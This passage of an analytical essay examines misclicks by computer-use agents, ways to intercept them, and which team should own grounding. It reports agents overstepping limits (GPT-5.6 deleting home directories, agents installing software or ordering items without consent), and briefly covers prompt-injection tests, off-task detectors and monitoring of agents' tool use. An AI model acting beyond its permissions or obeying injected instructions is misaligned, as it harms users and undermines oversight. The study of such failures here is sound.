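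The researchers tried this on Gitea, a site for sharing code, and on an online shop, both running on their own machines. When the program clicked a sample of points again, it got the same result at least 97.9% of the time on average. The maps also showed that, of the clicks box scoring rejected for landing outside the box, about one in five on Gitea and one in three in the shop did what the user wanted. A damage score should be zero for those clicks.

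Such a map separates clicks that do nothing from clicks that change data, which click accuracy does not. But it can't rank the changes, since adding a book to a basket and closing an account may both appear as data-changing requests. The method can also merge actions that should be kept separate. For example, the "Delete" links for three different labels on one Gitea page all opened the same confirmation dialog, and the program recorded them as equivalent. The method also works only on live web pages, so for desktop programs like those in ScreenSpot-Pro, people would have to supply the outcomes themselves or build a similar tool.

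People would therefore still have to label how serious each change is by noting whether a user can reverse it and for how long, what remains afterwards, and whether it affects anyone else. They would also need to estimate how often each kind of screen comes up in real use, because a test full of payment pages would otherwise exaggerate the danger.

Choosing which screens to test may take the most work. Zhang, Schoop and colleagues found that two existing collections of phone tasks consisted mostly of harmless browsing and searching, so they had to gather 250 new examples of actions with real consequences, such as sending a message or changing account details. On a benchmark built from harmless screens, every model would have a low stakes-weighted error, whatever the weights.

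## Catching wrong clicks before they do harm

An agent that sometimes clicks in the wrong place can still be safe to use if d, the chance that something stops or reverses a harmful click in time, is high enough. This is a middle position between demanding near-perfect grounding and waiting for better models.

To catch wrong clicks before they do harm, developers can have the agent decline to click when it is unsure, have a separate program inspect each click, ask the user to approve important actions, or let someone reverse them.

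### Declining to click when unsure

A model that outputs a single point gives no sign of how reliable that point is. *SafeGround* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2026) estimates reliability by giving the model the same screenshot and instruction ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ. If the ten points land close together, the click is probably right. If they scatter, the agent should abstain, either by declining to click or by handing over to a person or a stronger model.

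To measure the scatter, software divides the screen into small squares and joins neighbouring squares that contain many of the points into regions. Each region i gets a score Sᵢ for how densely the points fill it, and its share of the total score is sᵢ. The uncertainty is

U = 0.6 × (1 − Σ sᵢ²) + 0.2 × E + 0.2 × A

E is the entropy of the shares on a scale from 0 to 1. It is high when the score is spread evenly over the regions. A is 1 − (S₁ − S₂)/S₁, where S₁ and S₂ are the two highest scores, so A is close to 1 when the two best candidates are nearly tied. If "Review details" gets 80% of the score and "Pay now" gets 20%, U is about 0.39. If they get half each, U is 0.70.

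The agent then needs a threshold τ above which it abstains. The developer takes a set of screens with known targets and chooses α, the largest acceptable share of wrong clicks among those the agent goes ahead with. For each possible threshold, software counts the accepted clicks and the wrong ones among them, and calculates a 95% upper limit on the true error rate. It then picks the highest threshold whose limit is no more than α. Wang and colleagues state the resulting guarantee as

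Pr[ Pr(click is wrong | U ≤ τ) ≤ α ] ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is 0.05. The inner probability is the error rate among new clicks that the agent accepts. The outer one allows for an unlucky choice of calibration screens. In other words, the procedure should keep the error rate at or below α for at least 95% of the calibration sets a developer might happen to draw.

In the paper's main result, a small model, Holo1.5-7B, handled the ScreenSpot-Pro clicks for which its confidence was high, and Gemini 3 Pro handled the rest. Together they hit 58.66% of targets, compared with 52.41% for Holo alone and 53.28% for Gemini alone. Google had reported 72.7% for Gemini 3 Pro on the same benchmark, so the gain may depend on how the researchers ran Gemini.

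The risk level, 0.34, matters more for safety. It allows 34 wrong clicks in every 100 that the agent accepts, and no company would let an agent handle its payments at that level. Another model, GTA1-7B, couldn't meet any of the tested levels below 0.46. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that strict levels may be impossible to reach, because some wrong clicks are as tightly clustered as right ones, so no threshold can separate them. The calibration at least shows this before anyone uses the agent.

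A more accurate model could probably meet a stricter limit on its error rate, but proving it would take more data. Wang and colleagues calibrated on a fifth of ScreenSpot-Pro, about 316 items. Even if the agent had accepted all 316 clicks and every one had been correct, the upper bound on its error rate would have been about 0.9%. Proving a limit of 0.1% would take roughly 3,000 accepted clicks without an error, almost twice the number of items in the whole benchmark.

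The guarantee also depends on the agent's real screens resembling the calibration screens, and it limits only the average error rate. Suppose a tenth of an agent's accepted clicks are on payment pages, where 5.5% are wrong, and the rest are on ordinary pages, where 0.5% are wrong. The agent would meet a 1% limit overall, despite its much higher error rate on payment pages, where mistakes matter most.

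The method has another weakness on the invoice page. The squares are 14 pixels wide, but the gap between the two buttons is only 12. Points on both sides of the gap could therefore merge into one region, which the software would treat as agreement.

### Whether uncertainty estimates carry over to other models

A developer might use published tests to pick the best uncertainty measure. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* compared 27 measures on four open models and four benchmarks, ranking them by how well they separated wrong clicks from right ones. The rankings were fairly stable, with an average correlation of 0.71 between pairs of settings, where 1 means the same order. For a single model, the rankings were often almost identical across benchmarks.

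The measures' rankings on open models barely predicted their rankings on commercial ones, with an average correlation of 0.08. The researchers tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with the eight measures that don't require access to a model's internals. Wang and colleagues tested SafeGround's measure only on openly available models, so developers of commercial agents would have to test it again on their own models.

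Asking the model how confident it is can work surprisingly well. On ScreenSpot-Pro, this was the best measure of a click's risk for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Given one wrong click and one right one, it ranked the wrong click as riskier about 86% of the time, which is still far too unreliable to be the only protection for a payment.

The same study tested expressing uncertainty as a circle around the click that should contain the target's centre with a chosen probability. An agent could refuse to click whenever the circle touches a dangerous control. On the invoice page, the middle of "Review details" is 82 pixels from the edge of "Pay now", so the agent could click there if the circle's radius were under 82 pixels. Adjusting each circle to the model's uncertainty shrank the radius by 40% to 60% when the uncertainty estimates were good. But when screens in real use differed from those used for calibration,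 the circles could contain the target's centre less often than intended.

Sometimes every possible click is wrong because the target isn't on the screen. To detect this, *AdaGround* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) asks the model whether a marked click lies on the right element and whether anything on the screen could carry out the instruction. The agent abstains only if the average probability of "yes" is below 3%.

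OSWorld-G includes 54 instructions with no target on the screen. AdaGround abstained on 15 of them with an 8-billion-parameter model and on only 8 with a 32-billion-parameter model, and it clicked something on the rest. The researchers had set its abstention rule to avoid needless refusals, and it wrongly refused only 0.8% of the instructions that did have a target with the smaller model and 0.4% with the larger one. A stricter rule would presumably catch more absent targets but also wrongly refuse more often.

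AdaGround also provides some evidence that a model can check its own clicks, but only to a limited extent. It produces two candidate clicks by zooming in different ways, then has the same model choose between them when they disagree. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the smaller model's choices achieved 39% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought, and the larger model's achieved 36%. Wang and colleagues point out that if a model prefers a plausible wrong element, it brings the same preference to checking. They add that abstention doesn't replace user confirmation before consequential actions.

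### Checking each click from outside

A separate program can avoid repeating the agent's mistakes if it examines the click differently. The guardrail that Liu and colleagues built crops a 100-by-100-pixel square around the proposed click and compares it with reference pictures of permitted and restricted controls. It also compares the agent's written reasoning with descriptions of permitted and forbidden actions. If either the square or the reasoning resembles something forbidden, the guardrail blocks the click. The check takes about 14 milliseconds, so the screen has little extra time to change before the click.

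The researchers tested the guardrail on 260 ScreenSpot-Pro screenshots, simulating one correct click and three wrong ones on each. The guardrail blocked 87.4% of the wrong clicks and allowed 88.8% of the correct ones.

Three-quarters of the clicks in this test were wrong, so about 96% of the alarms were real. In ordinary use, wrong clicks are much rarer. If p is the share of clicks that are wrong, the share of alarms that are real is

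recall × p / [recall × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

If 1% of 10,000 clicks are wrong, the guardrail catches about 87 of the 100 wrong clicks. It also blocks about 1,109 (11.2%) of the 9,900 correct ones.

| Wrong clicks in 10,000 | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 874 | 1,008 | 46% |
| 100 | 87 | 1,109 | 7% |
| 10 | 9 | 1,119 | 0.8% |

For a task of 87 clicks, that means nearly ten false alarms. Users would probably soon start approving every flagged click without looking, including the wrong clicks. The problem gets worse as agents become more accurate, because the number of real alarms falls while the number of false ones stays about the same. Using the guardrail only on screens with a dangerous control would help. If one screen in ten has such a control, the user would see about one false alarm per task.

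The guardrail may also perform worse on real misclicks than on simulated ones. Its image check detects dangerous buttons largely by visual cues such as a red background or a warning icon. In a test with 20 plain grey buttons with labels such as "Send" or "Confirm", it caught none of the dangerous actions. The text check caught them all, but only because the agent's reasoning explicitly described something harmful, such as sending stolen passwords or keys.

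When an agent misclicks, its reasoning describes a harmless action. If the accounting site draws "Pay now" in the same grey as "Review details", the picture looks harmless and the text describes opening an invoice, so both checks could let the payment through. Liu and colleagues also reproduced seven harmful situations from OS-Harm. The guardrail blocked all seven, but only one involved a mismatch between intention and target, in which the agent was about to press "Install Now" instead of "Cancel". In the other six, the guardrail blocked the click because the button itself looked dangerous.

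A language model can examine a click more thoroughly. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) introduces a checker called DeAction and a test set called MisActBench, which contains 2,264 steps from agents' runs. Human annotators labelled 1,000 of the steps (44%) as off-task. DeAction quickly approves steps that are clearly part of the task. For the rest, it looks for malicious instructions on the screen, works out what the click would do, predicts the consequences, and compares them with the user's request. It doesn't need the agent's written reasoning, so innocent-sounding reasoning can't mislead it.

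The best version of DeAction caught 76.8% of off-task steps, and 89.9% of the steps it flagged were off-task. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 6.8% of correct steps. If 1% of steps were off-task, then in 10,000 steps it would catch about 77 of the 100 off-task ones and raise about 680 false alarms, so about one alarm in ten would be correct.

DeAction handles false alarms better than a system that interrupts the user, because it tells the agent why it flagged an action and the agent then proposes another. False alarms still take time, but Ning and colleagues found that agents with DeAction completed at least as many ordinary OSWorld tasks as agents without it.

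MisActBench hardly tests whether DeAction can catch misclicks, though. To do so, DeAction would have to recognise which of two neighbouring buttons lies under a pair of coordinates. More than half of the benchmark's off-task steps come from attacks in which the agent obeyed malicious instructions. The researchers found harmful accidents too rare to collect in large numbers, so they created many by having an agent carry out an unwanted task, such as deleting a file, and inserting those steps into a normal run. In these cases, the agent hit the button it was aiming at. An annotator also removed clicks on empty regions.

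### Asking the user first

In OpenAI's test of 607 tasks covering 20 kinds of action, Operator originally asked the user before taking 92% of risky actions, such as making purchases and sending emails. OpenAI estimates that these confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%, but it doesn't explain how it arrived at that figure.

Confirmation works well for some misclicks. If an agent clicks the wrong day in a calendar while preparing a payment, the user can see the wrong date and stop the payment when the agent asks for approval. The user may have to check the form itself, because the agent's message may give the intended date rather than the one it clicked.

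Confirmation fails when the misclick itself triggers the action, because the agent hasn't identified that click as one that needs confirmation. If OpenAI's 90% figure is right, mistakes that bypassed confirmation this way made up no more than about a tenth of the risk in its test. But Operator made only 13 mistakes in that test, so it provides little evidence about rare ones.

Better models don't seem to have made confirmation much more reliable. OpenAI reported a confirmation rate of 91.0% for ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives 93% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and between 91% and 94% for the models from GPT-5.2 onwards. For financial transactions, Sol asked for confirmation 98% of the time, compared with a reported 100% for GPT-5.5. Over roughly the same period, the best models' miss rate on ScreenSpot-Pro fell from 81.1% to 7.3%.

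The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI may have changed its tests. OpenAI also noted that many of ChatGPT agent's recorded failures were errors in the test, so a score in the low nineties may be close to the highest possible. Still, the figures are no reason to expect confirmation to improve as quickly as clicking has.

OpenAI's Operator and ChatGPT agent use a "watch mode" on sensitive sites such as email, where the agent pauses if the user becomes inactive or leaves the page. A user who is watching can interrupt a long sequence of mistakes, but can't react quickly enough to prevent a single wrong click. Watch mode therefore helps most when the user can still reverse the action.

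On web pages, a developer could catch wrong clicks without relying on the agent's judgment by adapting the request-blocking program from *Right Click, Wrong Box*. The adapted program would hold each data-changing request until the user approves it. If the agent pressed "Pay now" by mistake, the user would see a request to approve a payment. Because the program can't distinguish serious changes from trivial ones, users might get far too many approval requests unless someone specifies which changes matter.

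### Reversing the click afterwards

Undo functions have a major advantage over checks and confirmations because they cause almost no inconvenience when the click is right. An email program can hold every message for 30 seconds before sending it, without having to detect whether the click was a mistake. Recycle bins, document version histories and payment queues with an hour's delay work the same way.

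OpenAI judged that a user could easily have reversed eight of Operator's 13 mistakes (62%), which is the best available evidence on how often undo could help. But someone has to notice the mistake first. If users or agents noticed half of the reversible mistakes in time, undo would repair only 31% of all mistakes. Agents may do worse, since they sometimes overlook even an obvious failure and can misclick again while trying to fix a mistake.

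Developers of the underlying software control many of these functions. A company that makes computer-use agents can't add a waiting period to every bank's payment system. But it can save copies of files before the agent starts work, or have a program compare the result with the user's request while it can still be reversed.

Several protections together can be much stronger than one, but only if they fail in different cases. Suppose the invoice company uses Liu and colleagues' guardrail, which catches 87.4% of wrong clicks, and undo repairs 31% of those that get through. If the two are independent, harm occurs in

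h = 0.02 × 0.25 × 0.126 × 0.69 ≈ 0.00043

or about one in 2,300 clicks. If "Pay now" is a plain grey button that the guardrail never recognises, only undo is left, and the figure rises to about one in 290. The company would have the same two protections in both cases, but eight times as many unwanted payments in the second.

### How much accuracy interception can replace

Rearranging the formula for h shows how accurate an agent has to be for a given level of interception:

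p ≤ h / [q × (1 − d)]

If at most one click in 100,000 can be a harmful misclick, and a quarter of misclicks do damage, the highest acceptable miss rates are as follows.

| Interception rate, d | Highest acceptable miss rate, p |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.004% |
| 90% | 0.04% |
| 99% | 0.4% |
| 99.9% | 4% |

Intercepting wrong clicks strengthens the case for leaving grounding to better models. Without interception, an acceptable agent could miss only one click in 25,000, and no published result comes close to demonstrating that accuracy. If 99.9% of wrong clicks were intercepted, an agent that misses one click in 25 would be acceptable. A fixed limit on click accuracy alone would therefore block some agents that are safe enough in practice.

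But a developer has to build that interception and show that it works, which is safety work. OpenAI already treats confirmations and watch mode that way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company now monitors all of the model's tool use in its external deployment for misaligned behaviour, at "significant compute cost". It also reports that Astra is much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorised transactions or lose data, but not how many such incidents began with a misclick or how often monitoring stopped one.

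Interception also still depends on perception. Abstention relies on the model's guesses, confirmation relies on the agent recognising an important action, and undo relies on someone noticing what happened. Passing doubtful clicks to a second model helps less than it might, because different models often choose the same wrong element. Protections that respond to the real effect of a click, such as holding a request or delaying a payment, avoid most of this dependence.

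Measuring interception separately could greatly reduce the number of trials needed to test a safety limit. A developer could let the agent aim at "Review details", have a program secretly move the click to "Pay now", and count how often the rest of the system prevents or reverses the payment. If it does so in all 300 trials, d is above 99% with 95% confidence. If the developer also runs 3,000 ordinary clicks and none lands where it could do damage, p × q is below about 0.1%. Together, these results put h below one in 100,000 with at least 90% confidence, after 3,300 trials instead of the 300,000 needed to measure h directly. This holds only if the planted misclicks resemble the agent's own, because a button that looks harmless enough to fool the agent may also fool the program or person checking it.

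## Whether grounding belongs to safety teams

Someone has to run such trials, choose the limit and decide what happens to an agent that fails. In a large AI company, that could be the model team, which trains the agent and is responsible for how well it works, or the safety team, which looks for ways the agent could do harm. People who disagree about this often start with the definitions of "alignment" and "safety".

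### A slip by an agent that means well

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. He compares it to a human assistant who tries hard but may still misunderstand an instruction or overlook a side effect. More knowledge or skill would make the assistant better at the job, but not more aligned. By this definition, an agent that tries to click "Review details" but hits "Pay now" is no less aligned because of the mistake.

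Christiano accepts that a broader definition would be defensible, but he prefers the narrow one because a broader one would include many problems that he considers much less urgent and that probably need quite different techniques. Grounding does need different techniques, since developers improve it with labelled screenshots, sharper images and rewards for clicking inside the target box, none of which changes what the agent is trying to do. Whether it is less urgent depends on how much damage misclicks do.

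Part of the grounding problem belongs to alignment even on the narrow definition. Christiano expects an aligned AI to judge when to consult its operator, weighing how much the decision matters, how sure it is and how annoying the question would be. Suppose an agent has good evidence that it often misses small buttons, but still clicks a target right beside "Pay now" without zooming in first. Missing the target would be a failure of skill, but not zooming in may mean that the agent isn't trying very hard to avoid something its user would hate.

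In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano used the more specific term "intent alignment". Under either name, he is defining alignment, which is only one part of safety. A company could accept his definition and still ask its safety team to prevent mistaken payments that an agent makes while trying to do what the user wants.

### Misclicks as accidents

Two years before that post, Christiano co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which treats accidents as a safety problem whatever the system was trying to do. The paper defines accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge when people design machine learning systems badly. It notes that public discussions often use "AI safety" to mean reducing the risk of such accidents.

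Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by cause. A designer may give the system the wrong objective, or a good objective that is impractical to check often. Or the system may have the right objective and do harm only because poor training data or too weak a model left it with false beliefs. A grounding error closely fits this last description, since the agent has the right goal but a false belief about where the button is.

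Some misclicks also result from a wrong objective. In one of the paper's examples, a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room knocks over a vase in its path, because the reward ignores the vase. Training that rewards a click only for landing in the target's bounding box has the same flaw, because it treats all misses alike, however harmful. Making the model more accurate reduces misses but doesn't correct this flaw.

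Still, ordinary inaccuracy isn't one of the five research problems Amodei and colleagues put forward. The closest is distributional shift, where a system meets inputs unlike those in its training and makes bad decisions without warning. An example would be an agent that misclicks in an accounting program it has never seen. A misclick on a familiar page meets only the paper's general definition of an accident.

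The paper also gives a reason to care more about grounding in agents than in other software. A system with direct control can do harm that people can't necessarily correct, while one that only makes recommendations has limited power to do harm. If a program only highlights the wrong button, for example, the person using it can choose not to click.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likewise treats accidents as separate from misuse and misalignment, and recommends staged deployment and safety testing to reduce them. Both works support calling a harmful misclick a safety problem, but neither says that a safety team has to be the one to make clicks more accurate.

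### What car makers do about poor perception

Car engineers have had to decide how to treat a machine that works as built but misjudges what is in front of it. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers this case (ISO (2022)). It deals with hazards that remain when nothing has malfunctioned, whereas the older ISO 26262 series deals with hazards from malfunctions, such as a failed chip or a software fault. The first example of a cause in ISO 21448 is a function's inability to perceive its environment correctly, and the standard adds that such causes are relevant to systems that use machine learning.

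The standard's account of how harm happens resembles the formula for h. A weakness in perception causes hazardous behaviour only under certain conditions, much as an agent misses only some clicks (p). That behaviour then causes harm only if the surroundings contain something it can damage (q) and nobody regains control in time (1 − d).

ISO asks for an acceptance criterion, which describes the level of risk that is still reasonable. It could be a maximum number of incidents per hour, or one accident per so many kilometres, based on traffic statistics. The standard also covers restricting what the function may do, handing control to someone else, recommending whether to release the vehicle, and monitoring for problems afterwards. Under a comparable process, the invoice agent could have a maximum rate of unwanted payments and lose its permission to pay if it exceeded that rate.

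This is a good precedent for limiting the risk from the whole system. A car maker could meet the criterion with a mediocre camera by lowering the car's top speed, so the precedent doesn't support requiring a fixed score on ScreenSpot-Pro.

A misplaced click usually wastes a few seconds, while a car can kill someone, as people who would leave grounding to better models can object. This difference is a reason to set a looser limit for agents, or no limit where an agent can't do much damage, but it is a weaker reason to skip finding out how much damage an agent can do.

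They might also argue that grounding will soon be good enough to leave such a process behind. ISO excludes some mature technology, including airbags, because engineers already have well-established and trusted ways to design and test those functions. Computer-use agents have nothing comparable yet, so even a model that hits 99% of targets wouldn't qualify for the same exclusion.

The standard also does not cover deliberate attacks, which fall under a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434. Liu and colleagues group grounding errors with tampered screenshots because both lead to the wrong click, but a car maker would treat them separately. ISO has marked the 2022 edition for revision, according to its page.

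### Reliable clicks and safe systems

Nancy Leveson, a specialist in safety engineering, separates the reliability of a part from the safety of the system that contains it. Her *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003) compares reliability engineering with system safety. In a later book, *Engineering a Safer World*, she writes that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety," as quoted by Sherwood (2018) in *Relationship of reliability and safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers.

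Accurate clicking isn't necessary for safety if the agent's account can read invoices but not pay them, because a misclick can't send a payment. It isn't sufficient either, because an agent can click exactly where it intended and still pay by mistake if a banner has just pushed "Pay now" under the pointer.

Leveson's point is a problem for both sides. Developers who rely on better models make one part more reliable, but can't infer from this that the system is safe. A safety team that sets a minimum click accuracy makes the same inference, because it uses the part's reliability as a stand-in for the system's safety.

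Click accuracy does affect safety. In the same mailing-list exchange, the engineer Peter Bernard Ladkin objected to the stronger claim that researchers had debunked any correlation between the two. For a given set of permissions and checks, halving p still halves h. But accuracy is one of several things a developer can change, and someone has to look at all of them together, which a team that controls only the model is badly placed to do.

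### Whether better grounding counts as safety progress

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) makes the strongest published case for keeping safety researchers away from problems like grounding. It uses the word "safetywashing" for presenting ordinary gains in capability as advances in safety. It advises safety researchers to give less attention to problems that larger models will probably solve anyway, and to work on those that will remain or get worse.

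To find out which are which, they gave each of 26 chat models a general capability score based on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The score is the weighted combination of test results that best captures how the models differ, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then calculated its rank correlation with the models' results on various safety benchmarks, about half of which tracked general capability closely.

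The results were hard to guess in advance. Scores on MT-Bench, a common test of whether a model's answers please people, correlated with capability at 0.79. Resistance to sycophancy, or repeating a user's opinion back, correlated at −0.67, so more capable models tended to be more sycophantic. Ren and colleagues conclude that verbal arguments about what counts as safety are a poor guide and that researchers should measure the correlation instead. Their conclusion also applies to arguments from the definition of alignment.

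Ren and colleagues didn't test any grounding benchmark. Scores on ScreenSpot-Pro rose steeply across successive commercial models, which suggests that grounding correlates highly with general capability. But specialized training more than doubled a small model's score without increasing its size, so grounding can also improve largely on its own. In either case, a developer who announced a higher click score as a safety advance would be doing what Ren and colleagues warn against. OpenAI avoided this with GPT-6 Astra by listing the score under computer use rather than alignment.

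A measure of damage might give a different result. Ren and colleagues compared two common measures of calibration, meaning how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. In language models, the Brier score, which mixes calibration with accuracy, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure that isolates calibration had a correlation of only 0.20.

The stakes-weighted error is also a mixture, and it splits in a similar way:

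S = miss rate × average cost of a miss

For the two hypothetical models with 1,000 clicks each, multiplying the miss rate by the average harm per miss gives 0.04 × 10.09 ≈ 0.404 for Model A and 0.06 × 1.77 ≈ 0.106 for Model B. The miss rate probably falls as models become more capable, but the average harm per miss may not. In the ConClick experiment it probably rose, because a larger share of the remaining misses hit another element. If that pattern holds for other models, reducing the average harm per miss would be a job for safety researchers under Ren and colleagues' argument.

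A developer shouldn't use the average cost as a target by itself, however. A model could lower it by adding thousands of harmless misses.

The paper's advice is also about where researchers should spend their time, which is a different question from what a company should check before release. Ren and colleagues point out that benchmarks are useful beyond competition because they show how capable models are and so can guide policy. A safety team could follow the paper's advice by doing no research on grounding and still measure how often the next agent pays invoices by accident.

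### How developers class mistakes

OpenAI took a broad view of safety when it released Operator in January 2025. Its system card sorts the agent's risks by whether the user, the model or the website might be "misaligned."

| Risk | Who is "misaligned" | Main test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks | The user, who asks for something harmful | Harmful requests to an agent | Operator refused 97% |
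| Model mistakes | The model, which makes a harmful mistake | 100 everyday tasks without safeguards | 13 mistakes |
| Prompt injections | The website, which hides instructions for the agent | 31 scenarios that had fooled earlier versions | Operator was susceptible in 23%, down from 62% without safeguards |

Under this scheme, a misclick that pays an invoice is a safety matter and makes the model misaligned. The card's examples of mistakes range from a typo in an email to a large transfer to the wrong party.

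Readers on an online forum objected to the wording. One asked why anyone would call a model misaligned for making a mistake, since the word suggests intent, and wondered whether OpenAI was eroding the meaning of "alignment". Another thought it more likely that OpenAI had grouped accidents with deliberate acts as a reasonable starting point for building safeguards but had explained this badly. A further comment noted that the card never mentions that a model might act maliciously.

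The grouping makes sense for safeguards, because a prompt that asks the user to approve a payment works the same way whether the agent made an error or had a bad motive. It makes less sense for measurement, because a model team needs to know whether an error came from a bad plan or a bad click before it can fix it, and OpenAI's count of 13 doesn't separate them. The wording can also cause the confusion that worries Ren and colleagues. If every harmful mistake counts as misalignment, a model that only gets better at clicking appears to have become more aligned.

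In the Operator card, OpenAI sets a looser standard for mistakes than for some other risks. It says Operator meets the same "safety bar" as ChatGPT for harmful conversations, and it grades the agent against set criteria for biological risk and autonomy. For mistakes, OpenAI says only that it aims for a low baseline rate, and it gives no rate that would have stopped the release.

In 2026, OpenAI's system cards covered confirmations, data loss and unauthorised transactions, and Anthropic's included click accuracy until July. Google had reported click accuracy for Gemini 3 Pro. No developer appears to have published a misclick rate above which it would not release a model.

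### What has caused the reported damage

If agents mostly do damage in ways that don't involve clicking, a safety team with limited time should work on those first. People who hold this view argue that the serious cases involve commands, or agents that misjudge what they have permission to do. They can point to GPT-5.6, which wiped users' home directories through a faulty command.

A study of users tests this only partly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing*, searched Reddit for complaints about computer-use agents. They read 1,850 posts and kept 221, then interviewed 14 people who had used such agents. The table lists some of their cases alongside the one from GPT-5.6. The likely causes are judgements based on short descriptions of the cases.

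| Reported event | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 deleted users' files | Faulty command |
| An agent stopped a screen recording and lost the footage | Accidental click, intended target unknown |
| An agent ordered two items without telling the user | Unknown |
| An agent chose the 18th and 27th for a flight search instead of the 19th and 26th | Misclick on a neighbouring day, or misreading |
| Agents repeatedly selected the wrong spreadsheet column, often by one | Misclick or misreading |
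| Agents tried to install software without consent | Misjudged authority |

The study includes misjudged authority, but no user reports losing files to a destructive command. One user worried that an agent might "get mad or hallucinate" and erase the whole disk. Most of the harm that users reported came through the interface.

The lost recording, apparently the clearest case of damage from a stray click, may not be new evidence. The interviewee who described it may have been retelling Anthropic's 2024 account of Claude losing a recording. The wording almost matches, and the interviewee had listed experience only with another company's agent.

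The study's categories also make grounding errors look rarer than they may be. The wrong flight dates appear under inaccurate output and the wrong columns under poor recovery from errors, although either could have begun with a click one cell away from the target. One user complained that an agent announced a click at (637, 20) and then clicked at (1274, 40). Both coordinates are exactly doubled, which looks like the mismatch between screenshot and screen resolution that Anthropic warns developers about. The model may therefore have located the target correctly.

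Neither the news nor the study shows which cause is most common. Reporters are more likely to cover a wiped home directory than a wrongly paid invoice. Zhang, Chen and colleagues studied web browsing, where agents click a lot and run few commands, and didn't set out to measure how common each cause is. A fair reading is that the worst reported loss came from a command, while small losses through the interface are easy to find.

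This weakens the case for a safety programme devoted to grounding, but it does little to weaken the case for counting all accidental damage. A company that pays the wrong supplier loses the same money whether the agent misclicked or typed a wrong number. Counting incidents by outcome and then recording their causes would also supply the missing evidence.

### What commercial pressure rewards

Developers already have good reasons to improve grounding. Users notice when an agent can't press a button, and several participants in Zhang, Chen and colleagues' study gave up on agents that were slow or got stuck. One interviewee thought that even a security risk of "a few tenths of a percent" would put people off, because nobody would know whom to hold liable.

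Those pressures work best on frequent errors. Suppose an agent makes a million clicks, 20,000 of them miss, and 50 of those misses do irreversible damage. A change that prevents 1,000 harmless misses raises accuracy from 98.0% to 98.1%. A change that prevents all 50 harmful ones raises it by 0.005 percentage points, which no benchmark of ordinary size could detect. A team judged on accuracy or completed tasks would choose the first change, and most users would initially be happier with it.

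Rare errors often harm people who could not have prevented them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues observe that users often assume liability for an agent's errors. A developer then loses little from one unwanted payment unless the customer leaves or the story spreads.

Developers still have some incentive to prevent such losses. A single widely reported loss can do a developer lasting harm, and business customers can write compensation into their contracts. OpenAI also trained Operator to refuse banking transactions, giving up a useful feature to avoid expensive mistakes. In a test, Operator refused 94% of the time. But that restriction limits what the agent may do, and it came from the company's risk policy. Ordinary competition over click accuracy would probably not have produced it.

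This suggests dividing the work by the severity of the error. Commercial pressure can be relied on to reduce the many minor misses, and safety staff add more by finding the few serious ones. That takes far fewer people than training better models, but someone still has to choose the screens, judge how serious each outcome is and repeat the test for every release.

### How better grounding helps misuse

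An agent that reads the screen and clicks accurately is also more useful to someone with bad intentions. Ren and colleagues make the general point that more capable systems cause fewer random accidents but can do more harm when misused. Capability had a correlation of between −0.81 and −0.88 with scores on a test of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks, where a lower score means more dangerous knowledge.

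In Operator's system card, OpenAI reports testing whether the agent could help with steps towards a biological threat. It succeeded in 1% of attempts. In one task, it had to find a genetic sequence of the Ebola virus in a public database and report the first 60 letters. It reached the right page in all ten attempts but failed each time because it misread or miscounted the letters.

Tests of whether Operator could acquire money and computing power on its own went similarly. It created a Bitcoin wallet in 10% of attempts, or 30% with more detailed instructions. GPT-4o, the model OpenAI built it on, scored 86%, but apparently in an earlier version of the test that didn't require working through the screen. OpenAI found that Operator usually copied long keys and wallet addresses by reading them off the screen, and got characters wrong. It also made mistakes when editing code visually. OpenAI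 rated the agent "Low" for both kinds of risk.

Most of these were errors in reading and editing text, not grounding errors in the strict sense, so better clicking alone would have removed only some of the obstacles. But sharper images help a model both read small text and hit small buttons, so both abilities will probably improve together. OpenAI blamed the agent's visual input and its use of a cursor.

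The low ratings therefore depended partly on a weakness that OpenAI was trying to fix. A safety team couldn't assume the ratings held for a later agent with better vision and would have to run the tests again. This gives safety staff a reason to follow progress in grounding even if misclicks don't interest them.

It is also a reason not to ask safety teams to produce that progress. A safety team that trains a more accurate clicking model reduces accidents, but the same work lets a malicious user do more. A team that only measures the agent, restricts its permissions or makes payments reversible reduces accidents without that side effect. The difference may be small, because GPT-4o's result suggests that a determined user would often do better with commands than with a mouse.

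### Three ways to divide the work

A company has to decide who makes clicks more accurate, who measures the damage they do, and who can stop a release.

| Arrangement | Trains for accuracy | Measures damage | Can block release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model team alone | Model team | Model team | Model team |
| Safety team alone | Safety team | Safety team | Safety team |
| Shared | Model team | Safety team, by severity | Safety team |

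Leaving everything to the model team is simplest, because the people who find an error can fix it and nobody argues about whose job it is. This arrangement is enough for an agent that can't pay, send or delete anything. But the people who want to ship an agent also decide whether it is fit to ship, and they can quietly drop a test that has become inconvenient. Their usual measures also don't show the difference between Model A and Model B.

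Giving all grounding work to the safety team would be a poor use of the team's time. The team would need its own training data and computing power to repeat work that the model team does anyway, on a problem that largely calls for ordinary engineering. It would have less time for problems with no commercial sponsor. Measurements of grounding are trustworthy when the people making them didn't train the model. If the safety team did both jobs, the conflict of interest would remain.

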